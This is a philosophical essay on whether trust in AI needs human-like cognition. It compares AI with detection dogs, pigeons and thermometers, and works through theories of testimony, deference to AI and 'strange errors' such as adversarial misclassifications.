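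The opinion also specifies that a dog detects the odour of a drug, not the drug itself, so it should alert even if the drug has gone. In the terms Jacovi and colleagues use for AI, the contract is to detect odours. An officer who takes an alert to mean that there are drugs in the car is relying on the dog for something it can't do.

### The handler's part in an alert

Aldo's tests were useful only if he was responding to drugs and not to Wheetley. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) studied this problem in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, using 18 certified teams of dogs and handlers. Each team searched four rooms of a church twice, for a total of 144 searches. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark a scent's location in two of the rooms. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives.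 One room had only red paper, one had only decoys, one had paper at the decoys and one had neither. The decoys were hidden sausages and tennis balls (UC Davis Health, 2011).

All 225 alerts the handlers reported were therefore mistakes. Erowid's *False Alerts* lists 21 of the 144 searches as having no alerts. The average number of alerts didn't differ between the rooms, but in the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere. The paper, which only the handlers had reason to care about, affected where they reported alerts more than the sausages did.

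The experiment can't show whether the dogs followed unintended cues or the handlers saw alerts that weren't there, because the observers recorded only what the handlers reported. The researchers also gave every handler a reason to expect drugs, so the results don't show how often these teams would be wrong on an ordinary day.

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, tried a more realistic version. Teams searched three areas, two with a hidden target and one without. Half the handlers knew there were only two targets, and the rest weren't told the number. Knowing the number made no difference to the rate of false alerts, but both groups also reported the same degree of expectation that the last area held a target. Many teams had missed an earlier target, so even the informed handlers may have thought there was one left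 to find. The result is therefore weak evidence against the earlier study. It is also not very reassuring about dogs, because 8 of the 20 professional teams alerted in the empty area.

If the dogs were following their handlers, their errors came from a trait they share with us. Dogs are unusually good at reading human gestures, and a less sociable detector would have ignored the red paper. In this case, likeness to humans could make a source less reliable.

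### How many alerts are right

Even a very good dog can be wrong most of the time it alerts. Suppose a dog alerts to 90% of the items that carry a drug and to 5% of those that don't, and that 2% of all items carry it. Out of 1,000 items, 20 carry the drug and the dog alerts to 18 of them. It also alerts to 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 alerts are right, or about 27%:

P(drug | alert) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

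On a training course where half the items carry the drug, about 95% of the same dog's alerts would be right. The dog is equally good in both places, but it has far more chances to give a false alert when drugs are rare.

Even if the dog found every drug, the share of its alerts that were correct would rise only to 29%. If it still found 90% of drugs but gave false alerts to only 1% of clean items, that share would rise to about 65%. Aldo's training logs recorded that he always found the hidden drugs, but a court needs to know at least as much about how often he alerted when there was nothing to find.

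In *Harris*, the Supreme Court didn't say what percentage counts as a fair probability. An officer usually has other evidence too, such as a nervous driver, which raises the chance of drugs before the dog arrives. But the study in the church shows that an officer's suspicion can cause the dog's alert. He may then count the two as separate pieces of evidence when he has only one. The remedy is *blind* testing, in which the handler doesn't know where the drugs are. Harris's lawyers questioned whether Aldo had had enough of it, but they hadn't raised the point at trial, so the Court refused to consider it.

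The same arithmetic applies to the doctor's lung program and to a human radiologist with the same error rates, and whether the source thinks like us does not change the result.

### Pigeons and breast cancer

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, taught pigeons to sort microscope images of breast tissue into benign and malignant. A bird looked at an image on a touchscreen, pecked a blue or yellow button and received a food pellet for a correct answer. The birds began at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and reached about 85% after 15 days.

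Pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures, so these birds might have memorised the answers. The researchers tested this by mixing in images the birds had never seen. They gave food for either answer on the new images, so that the birds couldn't learn from the test. The birds got 87% of the familiar images right and 85% of the new ones, so they had evidently learned something general about how malignant tissue looks. Colour and brightness were part of it, since another group trained on single-colour images of matched brightness scored only about 70% on new ones.

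The birds did less well on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In spotting tiny specks of calcium, they averaged 84% on familiar images and 72% on new ones over the last four days of testing. Telling benign from malignant masses was harder still. After 80 days of training, two of the four birds were right about 80% of the time, roughly the score of a panel of radiologists who had judged the same masses. But on new images, all four birds did no better than chance. The two best birds had matched the radiologists' score by memorizing the images, which further testing on those same images would not have revealed.

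Levenson and colleagues also combined four birds' judgments of the tissue images. The combined judgments scored 0.99 on a measure of how well a judge separates two groups, while the individual birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85. The birds had already trained on all of these images, so the result doesn't show how well a flock would judge a new patient's tissue.

Levenson and colleagues suggest using pigeons to test such things as image quality, not to diagnose cancer, because their vision is similar to ours in important ways. The birds may have succeeded partly because they see as we do, which would support the evidence claim. But they had the same eyes and brains when they failed on the masses, so knowing that pigeon vision resembles ours would not have been enough to tell which tasks they had learned.

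### What made these sources trustworthy

Thermometers, dogs and pigeons all had narrow tasks, so testers could score them. A tester can hide a drug, or find out from a biopsy whether a mass was malignant. Repeated scoring showed where each source stopped working. Mercury thermometers were good enough near the boiling point of water but not at 350°C, and pigeons could judge slides but not masses. Someone also had to know these limits and act on them, which is why a dog needs a trained handler.

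These conditions can justify trust without any likeness to human thought. A dog that passes blind tests, and whose false alerts are rare enough for the job, is a counterexample to the claim that trust requires human-like thinking, even if that claim is limited to trust in judgement. Dogs are mammals with senses and emotions somewhat like ours, but an objection based on that similarity would change the requirement from "works as human cognition does" to "has something in common with us", which many untrustworthy things would meet.

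Some AI systems can meet the same conditions. The lung program has a narrow task, and biopsies can check its answers. AI weather models make forecasts that can be checked against the weather every day. A chat assistant that answers questions about anything is much harder to score, and its users seldom have any training.

### Is AI an instrument, an expert or neither?

Duede thinks these comparisons have limited use for deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that underlies most current AI. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that they can't be justified in the same way as when they rely on instruments or experts.

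A good test score alone can't justify trust in an AI system, either. Training can produce many networks that score equally well but behave very differently in use. Similarly, Regnault's mercury thermometers all agreed at 100°C but gave different readings at higher temperatures. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes AI systems as measuring instruments that learn, and warns that differently trained systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Researchers could borrow Regnault's remedy by training several networks and looking for cases where they disagree. As with thermometers, this would expose some bad networks without proving that the others were right.

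Duede divides instruments into two kinds. Some depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks electrons loose in a gas, and these free more electrons until the charge is large enough to detect. This happens whenever the conditions are right, whether or not the user understands it. A neural network has no such direct physical link to what it describes. It is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and the computer merely carries it out.

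Other instruments, such as computer simulations, depend on theory. Scientists choose a simulation's equations and methods for reasons they can state, so they know when those methods apply. Engineers can list every calculation in a neural network, but they usually can't say what general rules the calculations implement, so they don't know when those rules would fail.

Experts are different again because other experts can examine their reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's reputation, but only because someone has checked the proof. Duede argues that even if a neural network has reasons, nobody can examine them in this way. The techniques he considers estimate how an output would change if the input changed, which is not how scientists assess a colleague's argument.

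Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification, perhaps from experiments on the networks themselves. But he doesn't discuss animals, and a detection dog fits his categories no better than a neural network does. It can't give reasons, nobody designed its brain from theory, and its alerts are not as regular as a Geiger counter's clicks. If tests can justify relying on a dog, we already have a model for relying on something opaque that has learned its task. Duede could answer that a police search requires only a fair probability, while science requires much more. That seems right, but it means science needs more evidence of the same kind.

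### Users as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, takes animals as the model. Wood focuses mainly on opaque AI in war and proposes that soldiers think of themselves as its handlers instead of its users. A handler expects the animal to misbehave sometimes, learns to sense when it is likely to, and takes responsibility for letting it off the leash. Wood thinks handling depends more on familiarity than on transparency, and therefore recommends that handlers be present while engineers train the system, see its mistakes and try to trick it into making more. Wood also recommends that they help investigate failures afterwards.

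Much of this is sensible whether or not one likes the analogy. People who have spent weeks trying to break a system will probably know its limits better than people who have read the manual. Wood's confidence in the handler's "gut feelings" is less convincing. The handlers in the church had up to 18 years' experience and still reported alerts where there was nothing to smell. Wood concedes that owners who know their pets well are not always better at predicting what they will do, and that some technical knowledge is also needed.

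Familiarity may also do less for AI than it does for dogs. *You Are Not My Handler!* compared how nine detection dogs worked with a familiar handler and with a new one. The dogs found more targets with the familiar handler, and three didn't work for the new one at all. With the new handler the dogs lowered their tails more and were more often distracted, and the more distracted they were, the less they found. A handler can see that a dog is distracted and discount its work. The lung program gives no such signs, and it will mark an unfamiliar kind of scan in the same way as any other unless its makers have built in a warning. It also won't perform better for a familiar doctor. In this respect it is more like a gun, which one handler in *Insights from the field* contrasts with a dog because a gun fires the same for anyone.

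Wood also notes that a dog's mistake is usually limited to one dog on one occasion, whereas a fault in a networked AI system can spread to many weapons at once. Handlers have to watch for different signs too, because dogs err out of fear or frenzy and AI systems err because of programming faults, poor training data or enemy interference. Attachment to a machine is another danger. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, although robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests that handlers could get to know the software but treat the machine that carries it as expendable.

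The last difference is sincerity. Wood thinks dogs and people can show each other that they are sincere, and that this supports other kinds of trust between them. Engineers could train an AI system to give similar signals, but a handler who sees those signals as mere programming would have no reason to be reassured.

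## The testimony answer: why we believe other people, and whether AI can be believed in the same way

Being told something by a person is different from reading a thermometer or seeing a dog give an alert. If a colleague looks at the lung scan and says "that's a cancer", the doctor will probably believe it without asking how often the colleague has been right before. Philosophers call this way of learning *testimony*, a term that covers casual remarks as well as statements in court. Most of what anyone knows about history or distant countries comes from it. Chat assistants also answer in sentences, but whether we may believe them as we would believe a colleague depends on what justifies believing the colleague.

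### Evidence that the speaker is reliable

David Hume thought we are right to believe other people only because experience has taught us that they usually tell the truth. He traced our confidence in witnesses to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*). Philosophers call this view *reductionism* because it reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference. We hear what someone says, remember that such people have usually been right about such things, and infer that this person is probably right too.

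This evidence is hard to collect because we check much of what Alice says against what Bill says, and we usually check Bill by asking someone else. James Van Cleve replies that he has confirmed thousands of statements for himself, many of them about whether there was beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall. He thinks the number of successful checks matters, not the share of his beliefs he has checked. But success in checking everyday statements is little evidence that what people tell us about ancient Greece is true. Reliabilists face the same difficulty when they try to say how reliable a program is in general.

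Elizabeth Fricker defends a more local version, in which hearers need reasons to think that the speaker is reliable about the subject on that occasion, and should watch for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Critics find even this too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of asking a stranger in a foreign country the way to your hotel. You seem justified in believing the answer, although you know almost nothing about the stranger. Three-year-olds also seem justified in believing their parents, whose track records they can't have checked. Some reductionists reply that the traveller can draw on the context. Van Cleve accepts that small children's beliefs are useful to them without yet being justified.

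Reductionism may have faults as a theory of conversation, but it allows us to believe a speaker that lacks a human mind if we have evidence that the speaker is reliable. The doctor may have better evidence about the program than about the colleague, since perhaps nobody has checked how often the colleague's past diagnoses were right.

Watching for signs of error is a different matter. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, uses a simple model to show how much it can contribute. Suppose an AI system's statements are true with probability *a*. The user can tell true statements from false ones with probability *b*, and believes only those that seem true. The share of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is then

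P(true | believed) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If the system is right 60% of the time and the user sorts correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the resulting beliefs will be true. A mediocre source can therefore be quite useful to someone who knows the subject. But if *b* is 0.5, the share of true beliefs is just *a*, so the user's vigilance adds nothing. The doctor who sees nothing on the scan is close to this position. If false statements sound *more* plausible than true ones and *b* drops to 0.4, only half of the beliefs will be true, compared with 60% if the user believed everything the system produced. Iizuka warns that we don't know whether AI systems give recognisable signs of falsehood as people do, and that users who unconsciously treat a system as a person may look for the wrong signs.

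### Believing by default

Thomas Reid argued that if experience taught us to believe people, small children would be the least trusting of us, but in fact they are the most. He thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they are told. *Anti-reductionists* agree that we may believe a speaker unless we have a defeater, such as evidence that the speaker is lying.

Of these theories, Reid's comes closest to requiring that a speaker be like us, because it depends on how human beings are made. Software has no natural tendency to tell the truth, although its developers may train it to. We still tend to believe it. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, mention an 86-year-old British woman who began her Google searches with "please" because she assumed that someone at Google's headquarters was looking after them.

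C. A. J. Coady tried to justify default belief without relying on human nature. He imagined that we meet Martians and want to learn their language. We could do so only by matching their words to the things around them when they speak, which means assuming that they mostly describe those things correctly. Coady concluded that any testimony we can understand must be generally reliable. Peter Graham objects that the members of a community could be honest and understand one another but have terrible memories. We could learn their language from remarks about things in plain view, but we would be foolish to believe what they say about last week.

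Coady's argument is even weaker for a language model. To understand the Martians, we would have to find out that their words fit the world. A model writes in a language we already know, so we can understand its sentences without finding out whether they fit the world.

Tyler Burge instead requires a source to be rational. He argues that a statement that makes sense and is presented as true seems to come from a being that can reason, and that reason generally leads to truth. He wrote that "intelligible affirmation is the face of reason". Critics ask why we should assume that the speaker's reason is working properly. Language models raise a more basic doubt, because they can produce intelligible affirmations whether or not they reason in Burge's sense. But Burge doesn't require the speaker to reason by the same steps as the hearer, so a rational Martian would qualify.

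Jennifer Lackey thinks believing people by default is too permissive. Suppose some aliens drop a notebook in which they appear to have written, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten several of their friends. You have no evidence that this is false, but you also don't know whether the aliens are sincere, or whether the words mean the same thing in their language as in yours. Lackey concludes that a hearer needs some positive reason to believe a speaker, though less than a strict reductionist would demand, and that the speaker must actually be reliable. Some anti-reductionists disagree and would believe the notebook.

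This dispute matters less for AI than one might expect. Anyone who knows that chat assistants sometimes invent facts already has a reason to doubt them. To remove that doubt, they would have to learn how often the assistant they are using invents facts on the kind of question they are asking, which is the same evidence Fricker wanted.

### Taking someone's word

Neither view explains why people mind when others don't believe them. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) imagines a woman who sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. If he treats her remark as no reason to believe it is noon, he slights her, unless he doubts only her watch. Someone who overhears her can ignore the remark without slighting anyone. Hinchman concludes that to tell people something is to invite them to trust you. If they accept and someone later challenges them, they may hold you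 responsible for giving a reason.

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) similarly argues that speakers give others a reason to believe by openly taking responsibility for the truth of what they say. On this *assurance view*, that reason is different in kind from evidence. A fingerprint is evidence that you were in the shop whether or not you meant to leave it, but you can't assure someone of something by accident.

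The best-known objection again comes from Lackey. In her example, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn eavesdrops. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say. Your friend assured only you, but it is hard to see how that makes your belief better justified than hers. The theory also seems to exclude young children, who learn from their parents but can't yet grasp the layered intentions (she intends me to recognise that she intends…) through which an assurance is meant to work.

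Evelyn's case suggests that assurance matters more indirectly. People who will have to answer for a mistake have a reason to check before they speak, and this benefits eavesdroppers as much as the person addressed. Accountability would then be evidence of reliability after all. Unlike Evelyn, you would still have a right to complain to your friend if the shop is closed, but that right doesn't make the shop more likely to be open.

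The assurance view requires a source to be accountable, but not to be similar to us. A Martian could give its word if it understood what it was promising and could answer for it later. Being human isn't enough, since a person can't give their word while talking in their sleep.

### Why some philosophers say we can only rely on AI

Current AI systems seem to fail this requirement. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that they can't be trusted on accounts of trust that require the trusted party to have emotions or be responsible for its actions. They do satisfy a "rational" account, on which trust is a prediction that something will perform, but Ryan regards that as reliance, not trust. In Ryan's view, calling AI trustworthy also diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

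*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) applies the argument to doctors and patients. A doctor who has treated a chronically ill man for 15 years cares about his interests and has an obligation to him, and Hatherley argues that neither can be true of an AI system. If an AI system's wrong diagnosis led to a death, we would look for someone to blame among its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and it would make no sense to blame the system.

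Hatherley's practical worry is that if AI becomes better than doctors, relationships in medicine would become shallower, even if diagnoses improved. A doctor who knows that a program is more accurate ought to defer to it, so the patient would in effect be relying on the program. Trust in doctors matters because patients who have it are more willing to reveal sensitive information and follow treatment.

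This loss matters, but it isn't a reason to disbelieve the diagnosis. A patient could reasonably accept an accurate result from a program and still want a person to explain it and stay with the case. Hatherley is arguing about which relationships are worth having, and accepts that an AI system can be reliable.

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) makes the stronger claim that a lack of accountability also threatens knowledge. Research teams divide their work so finely that no member can vouch for the whole result. Each has to trust that the others were honest and careful, often without the expertise to check. They also have to accept one another's value judgements, such as how to trade one kind of risk against another. Peer review and careful record-keeping reduce the need for trust, but they also depend on honest reviewers and record-keepers.

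On the usual view, as Koskinen reconstructs it, a scientist may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Opaque AI doesn't meet this condition, because nobody fully understands how it reaches its results. Treating the scientist and the AI system as a single extended agent, with the human responsible for both, would leave the scientist answering for a part they don't fully understand.

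How serious this is depends on what the responsible person has to understand. A dog handler only has to know when the dog tends to be wrong. If that kind of understanding is enough, someone can take responsibility for an opaque AI system too. Koskinen's point about value judgements then becomes practical. Someone has to decide how suspicious a spot must look before the lung program marks it, which means weighing missed cancers against needless biopsies. The doctor should be able to find out who made that choice and why.

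### Reliability without moral trust

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, accept that AI can't be morally trustworthy but argue that it doesn't need to be. Their example is a tool that American child-welfare workers use when someone reports suspected mistreatment. It combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts how likely the child-welfare service is to become involved in the long run. Above a certain score an investigation is mandatory, and otherwise the worker decides. The workers know things the score doesn't take into account, such as the fact that parents in a custody battle sometimes report each other repeatedly.

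These workers need to know how much weight to give the score, and making the tool seem caring or conscientious would not help them. Dorsch and Deroy recommend telling them how reliable the system is. They compare this to *metacognition*, a person's ability to judge the quality of their own information. They cite experiments in which people who saw reliability scores got better at judging when to rely on a system. They limit the proposal to systems trained on data with known right answers, because nobody can calculate a reliability score without those answers.

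A source with no motives can have an advantage. Paul Faulkner argued that testimony needs more scrutiny than perception because people can lie, while tables and chairs can't. Agency lets people act with good will, but it also lets them deceive. Dorsch and Deroy give the example of a cousin you know to be both reliable and immoral. Her reliability might then be a reason *not* to trust her.

But a reliability score gives a doctor only part of what a good colleague does. Because it is an average, it can't flag an odd case the way a colleague does by saying "I'm not sure about this one." The doctor also has to rely on the developer's honesty about the score, which means placing moral trust in the people who tested the program instead of in the program itself.

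### Testimony without a testifier

Other philosophers think "testimony" can include what machines tell us. Suppose an automated call warns you of a strange charge on your credit card. You can surely learn about the charge from the call, although a recorded or synthetic voice knows nothing. Christopher Green argues that this is real testimony, because your belief has the same content and standing as one from a human caller, and you used the same abilities to form it.

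Elizabeth Fricker calls such messages "fake testimony". She accepts that we can believe an automated airport announcement, because it relays what is known. The airline's staff know when the plane leaves. But if the lung program finds a cancer that no doctor had noticed, it is not passing on anything that anyone knew, so her reason doesn't apply.

Lackey's case of a creationist teacher suggests that a speaker may not need to know something to pass on knowledge of it. The teacher doesn't believe in human evolution but teaches it accurately from the textbook, and Lackey thinks the pupils come to know it. Her critics reply that the real testimony comes from the school board, or that pupils can't gain knowledge from someone who doesn't believe the lesson. Even if Lackey is right, somebody knew the facts in the textbook. We need another reason to believe the lung program, and its test results are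 the obvious one.

Freiman and Miller propose a middle category, *quasi-testimony*. Under certain conditions, a machine's output can work like an assertion, but it differs from human assertion in four ways. It isn't imaginative or playful, it is scripted for a narrow context, it contains different kinds of errors, and its speaker has no moral worth. The first two differences are out of date, since a chat assistant built on a language model can write a limerick and then answer a tax question. Of the two that remain, the difference in errors is evidence about when to believe a machine, while moral worth concerns what we owe a speaker.

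Freiman has since coined "AI-testimony" for such outputs. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new terms do much to settle when we should believe AI. Bell suggests treating an AI system *as if* it were a human witness, the way scientists use a model, and asking each time whether the similarities and differences matter to the question. This seems more useful, since a comparison with a human expert might help the doctor handle a disagreement with the program but be useless for deciding whom to sue.

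### Deferring to AI as an authority

Lange (2025) discusses disagreement in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and argues that some AI systems are already *epistemic authorities*, even if they have no beliefs, because their reliability is what matters. An epistemic authority is someone who is in a much better position than you to find the truth about a subject, and who is able and willing to help you find it.

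*Preemptionism* is the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons. On this view, if a program beats a doctor on average, mixing in the doctor's opinion can only make the result worse. Lange rejects this for AI because even a superior program may have missed something the doctor knows, and its impressive record may lead people to assume that it hasn't. The program may also give the doctor a conclusion without any reasons to support it. Lange admits that human experts are often opaque too, but thinks we can partly reconstruct their reasoning because we share a framework with them.

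Lange's alternative is to count the program's output as one strong reason among others. A user should defer by default, but hold back if

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider.

Suppose the doctor knows that the patient once had tuberculosis, which can leave scars that look like tumours. If the program was given only the scan, the fourth condition applies. If the doctor has only looked at the same scan and seen nothing, none of the four conditions clearly applies, and the doctor should defer to the program.

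A small calculation shows what each side gets right. Say that a spot has an even chance of being cancer, that the program is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and that their errors are independent. The program reports cancer and the doctor disagrees. Then

P(cancer | they disagree) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

The program's verdict is still more likely to be right, as preemptionists say. But the doctor's disagreement should lower confidence in it from 90% to 69%, which could matter a good deal if the treatment is dangerous. If a second doctor of equal skill independently saw no cancer, confidence would fall to 36%, and the program's verdict would probably be wrong. Under Lange's own rule, a user who finds none of the warning signs simply defers, which ignores the drop to 69%. In this respect the rule is closer to preemptionism than Lange suggests.

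The calculation doesn't include how the program works. Similarity could still matter, because the calculation assumes that the program and the doctor make mistakes independently. A program that had learned to read scans exactly as the doctor does would tend to make the same mistakes, so its agreement with the doctor would be weaker evidence.

### Do we trust people because their minds work like ours?

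Someone could accept all of this and still think human testimony deserves more trust from the outset. Richard Foley gave perhaps the best argument for this in 2001. I can't avoid trusting my own eyes and memory to some extent. Other people have broadly similar faculties and learned to use them in similar surroundings, so it would be inconsistent to trust myself and give them no weight at all. This argument doesn't obviously extend to a neural network.

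We may not know our own minds very well. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when they gave their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

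In another study, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked to name a detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their judgements, but work out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and report that.

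This doesn't mean that people never know why they did something. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later argued that people report their thoughts much more accurately if they think aloud during a task than if they explain themselves afterwards. But much expert judgement, including a radiologist's first impression of a scan, happens too fast for the expert to think aloud.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, our trust in colleagues can't usually be based on having seen that they reason as we do, because we don't know in enough detail how we reason ourselves. Foley's argument survives, because it assumes only that other people are about as reliable as we are in similar conditions. We support that assumption mostly by comparing answers and finding that other people also see the bus coming and remember the same dinner. This is similarity in behaviour, and we can establish it without knowing anything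 about anyone's brain. People who behave alike may also share weaknesses, as the shoppers did. Koskinen notes that researchers' thinking isn't fully transparent even to themselves, which is one reason scientific communities have procedures for checking each other's work.

### Is there a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, concluded that many people expect too much of AI. We accept a judge's stated reasons for a decision without asking how the judge's neurons produced it, even though those reasons may leave out biases the judge is unaware of. Demanding a full account of an algorithm's inner workings would hold it to a standard that no human meets. Zerilli and colleagues therefore want explanations of algorithms to resemble the ones people give for their own actions. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's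 idea of the *intentional stance*, in which we explain behaviour by treating something as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right, and that some situations, including automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. A missed stop sign shows why someone might want this. If a driver misses the sign because her children were fighting in the back, we understand what happened and roughly how often it will happen again. If a car's software misreads the sign, every car with the same software may do the same, and engineers can't work out what to repair from being told that the car "thought" the road was clear.

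This reply bases the higher standard on consequences, so the standard should vary with them. It would be reasonable to demand more of software that controls a million cars than of a program when a doctor checks every output. Our familiarity with human mistakes also matters, but only because it helps us predict them.

Uwe Peters gives a different answer in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2023). He argues that when people give reasons for a decision, they both describe how they made it and put themselves under pressure to act accordingly. A doctor who tells colleagues "I send every spot of this size for a biopsy" will feel bound to do so with the next one, and the colleagues may object if the doctor doesn't. Even if the doctor partly invented the reason at first, it becomes more accurate over time. A program that explains a classifier's output has no such effect on the classifier.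 People used to human reasons may expect the explanation to hold in future cases, even though nothing ensures that it will.

This is the best defence of a double standard, because it identifies an effect of human explanations that would make them more reliable. How strongly people's stated reasons govern them is an empirical question, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers are a reason not to assume that they do so strongly. People can also help hold a program to its explanations. Testers could record the rule that an explanation implies, check it against the program's next thousand decisions, and withdraw the program if it breaks the rule too often. The doctor could then count on the explanation, even though the pressure on the program came from outside.

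### What an alien but accountable system could offer

An AI system with nothing like a human mind can satisfy a reductionist if it passes enough tests on the right kind of case. Reid's default trust in human beings doesn't extend to it, because that trust depended on a tendency humans share by nature. Burge's kind of default trust could apply only if the system is rational, and its fluency doesn't show that it is. But default trust mainly helps people who lack evidence about a speaker, so someone who has a good set of test results can do without it.

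Assurance is the difficult case. If we assume that present systems have no intentions, they can't give their word, but a company can give its word about what its system says, and courts can hold the company to it. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay, suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The customer could hold the airline accountable, as Hinchman requires, even though the chatbot had answered his question.

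Having to pay compensation for errors makes a company more careful only if people can find and trace them. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, use theories of testimony to set conditions for an AI system, without assuming that it believes anything. The system should show where its competence ends, let users inspect and challenge the basis of an answer, and treat users' knowledge as worth considering. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, add technical records of where information came from. Karnatak and colleagues regard all three of their conditions as necessary when professionals use generative AI in their reasoning. That seems too strict as a general rule, because we are right to believe a thermometer even though we can't challenge its readings. The conditions matter most where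 test results are limited, as they are for chat assistants.

For the doctor, this could mean a lung program that flags scans unlike those it was tested on, a manufacturer that has to investigate when the doctor reports an error, and a hospital that is accountable to the patient. None of these requires the program to read a scan the way a radiologist does. The program still wouldn't care about the patient, so someone who wants a doctor who does will need a human one.

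## The similarity answer: unlike minds fail in ways a success rate does not show

A defender of similarity can accept that the lung program has passed its tests and that its manufacturer will answer for its mistakes, but still object that a success rate counts errors without describing them. We can guess what a human colleague's errors are like because we make similar ones, but we can't do this for a program that works differently. A few of its errors might be much worse than any a person would make.

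### Roger and the hippopotamus

Paul Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, raised this objection in a 2020 talk. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) retells his example. A man called Roger looks at photographs and says which ones show cubes. He is almost always right, so we assume he knows what a cube looks like. Then he looks at a picture of a cube and says it is a hippopotamus.

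If Roger has labelled 10,000 photographs, this mistake lowers his success rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, but it would make most of us doubt that he had understood the pictures he got right. Humphreys called such mistakes *statistically insignificant but serious errors*. According to Durán, Humphreys thought one such error was enough reason to stop treating an otherwise reliable algorithm as a source of knowledge.

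The mistake itself is harmless, since anyone who can see the photograph will ignore Roger's answer. But it is evidence that he has been getting right answers by some method other than recognising cubes. If so, we don't know where else that method fails.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) distinguishes justification, which requires only that error be unlikely overall, from knowledge, which requires that the particular belief could not easily have been wrong. Suppose the lung program correctly reports a cancer but would also have reported one in an almost identical healthy lung. The doctor's belief would be true, and a good test score might justify it, but the doctor would have been lucky. Whether such a belief counts as knowledge depends on what "almost identical" means, because two scans that are nearly the same to the program may look quite different to the doctor.

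### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine that an oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, while an AI system with the same data judges the patient ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the AI system in 990. On a simple reliabilist view, the AI system's answer is better justified because its success rate is higher.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that the two figures don't show what the errors were like. We seldom notice this omission with people, because our knowledge of human error is "woven into our shared cognitive backdrop". If someone tells us that an oncologist is wrong 5% of the time, we picture borderline cases and overlooked test results. We have no such picture of the errors behind the AI system's 1%. Anyone who compares the figures directly tacitly assumes that the system errs as people do, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an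 unjustified form of anthropocentrism. They think a general distrust of AI would be just as anthropocentric, and recommend studying its errors carefully instead.

They define a *strange error* by two conditions, subtlety and radicality. An error is subtle if it results from a change in the input that people don't notice or think irrelevant, and radical if people who knew the right answer would find it radically wrong. In a 2014 example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

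Somebody designed that image to fool the network, but ordinary photographs can also lead a standard network to make radical errors. Researchers have collected such photographs in a dataset called ImageNet-A. Rathkopf and Heinrichs attribute these errors to a difference in how people and networks arrange the possible answers. If we weren't sure that an animal was an elephant, our second guess might be a hippopotamus, while a network's might be something that would never occur to us.

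This explanation works only for tasks with many possible answers. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a mistake can be radical when the only answers are yes and no, so their chemotherapy case illustrates the concept poorly. A better example is their imagined program that chooses among hundreds of neurological problems and mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis. But a program that only says whether a scan shows cancer could surely also make a radical mistake, by missing a tumour that any medical student would see.

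The comparison is also rather generous to people, because it considers normal people in favourable conditions. A tired doctor who files a result under the wrong patient's name can produce a report as far from the truth as any network's. But we have long experience of human errors, even outrageous ones, so hospitals know this happens and can guard against it by checking names.

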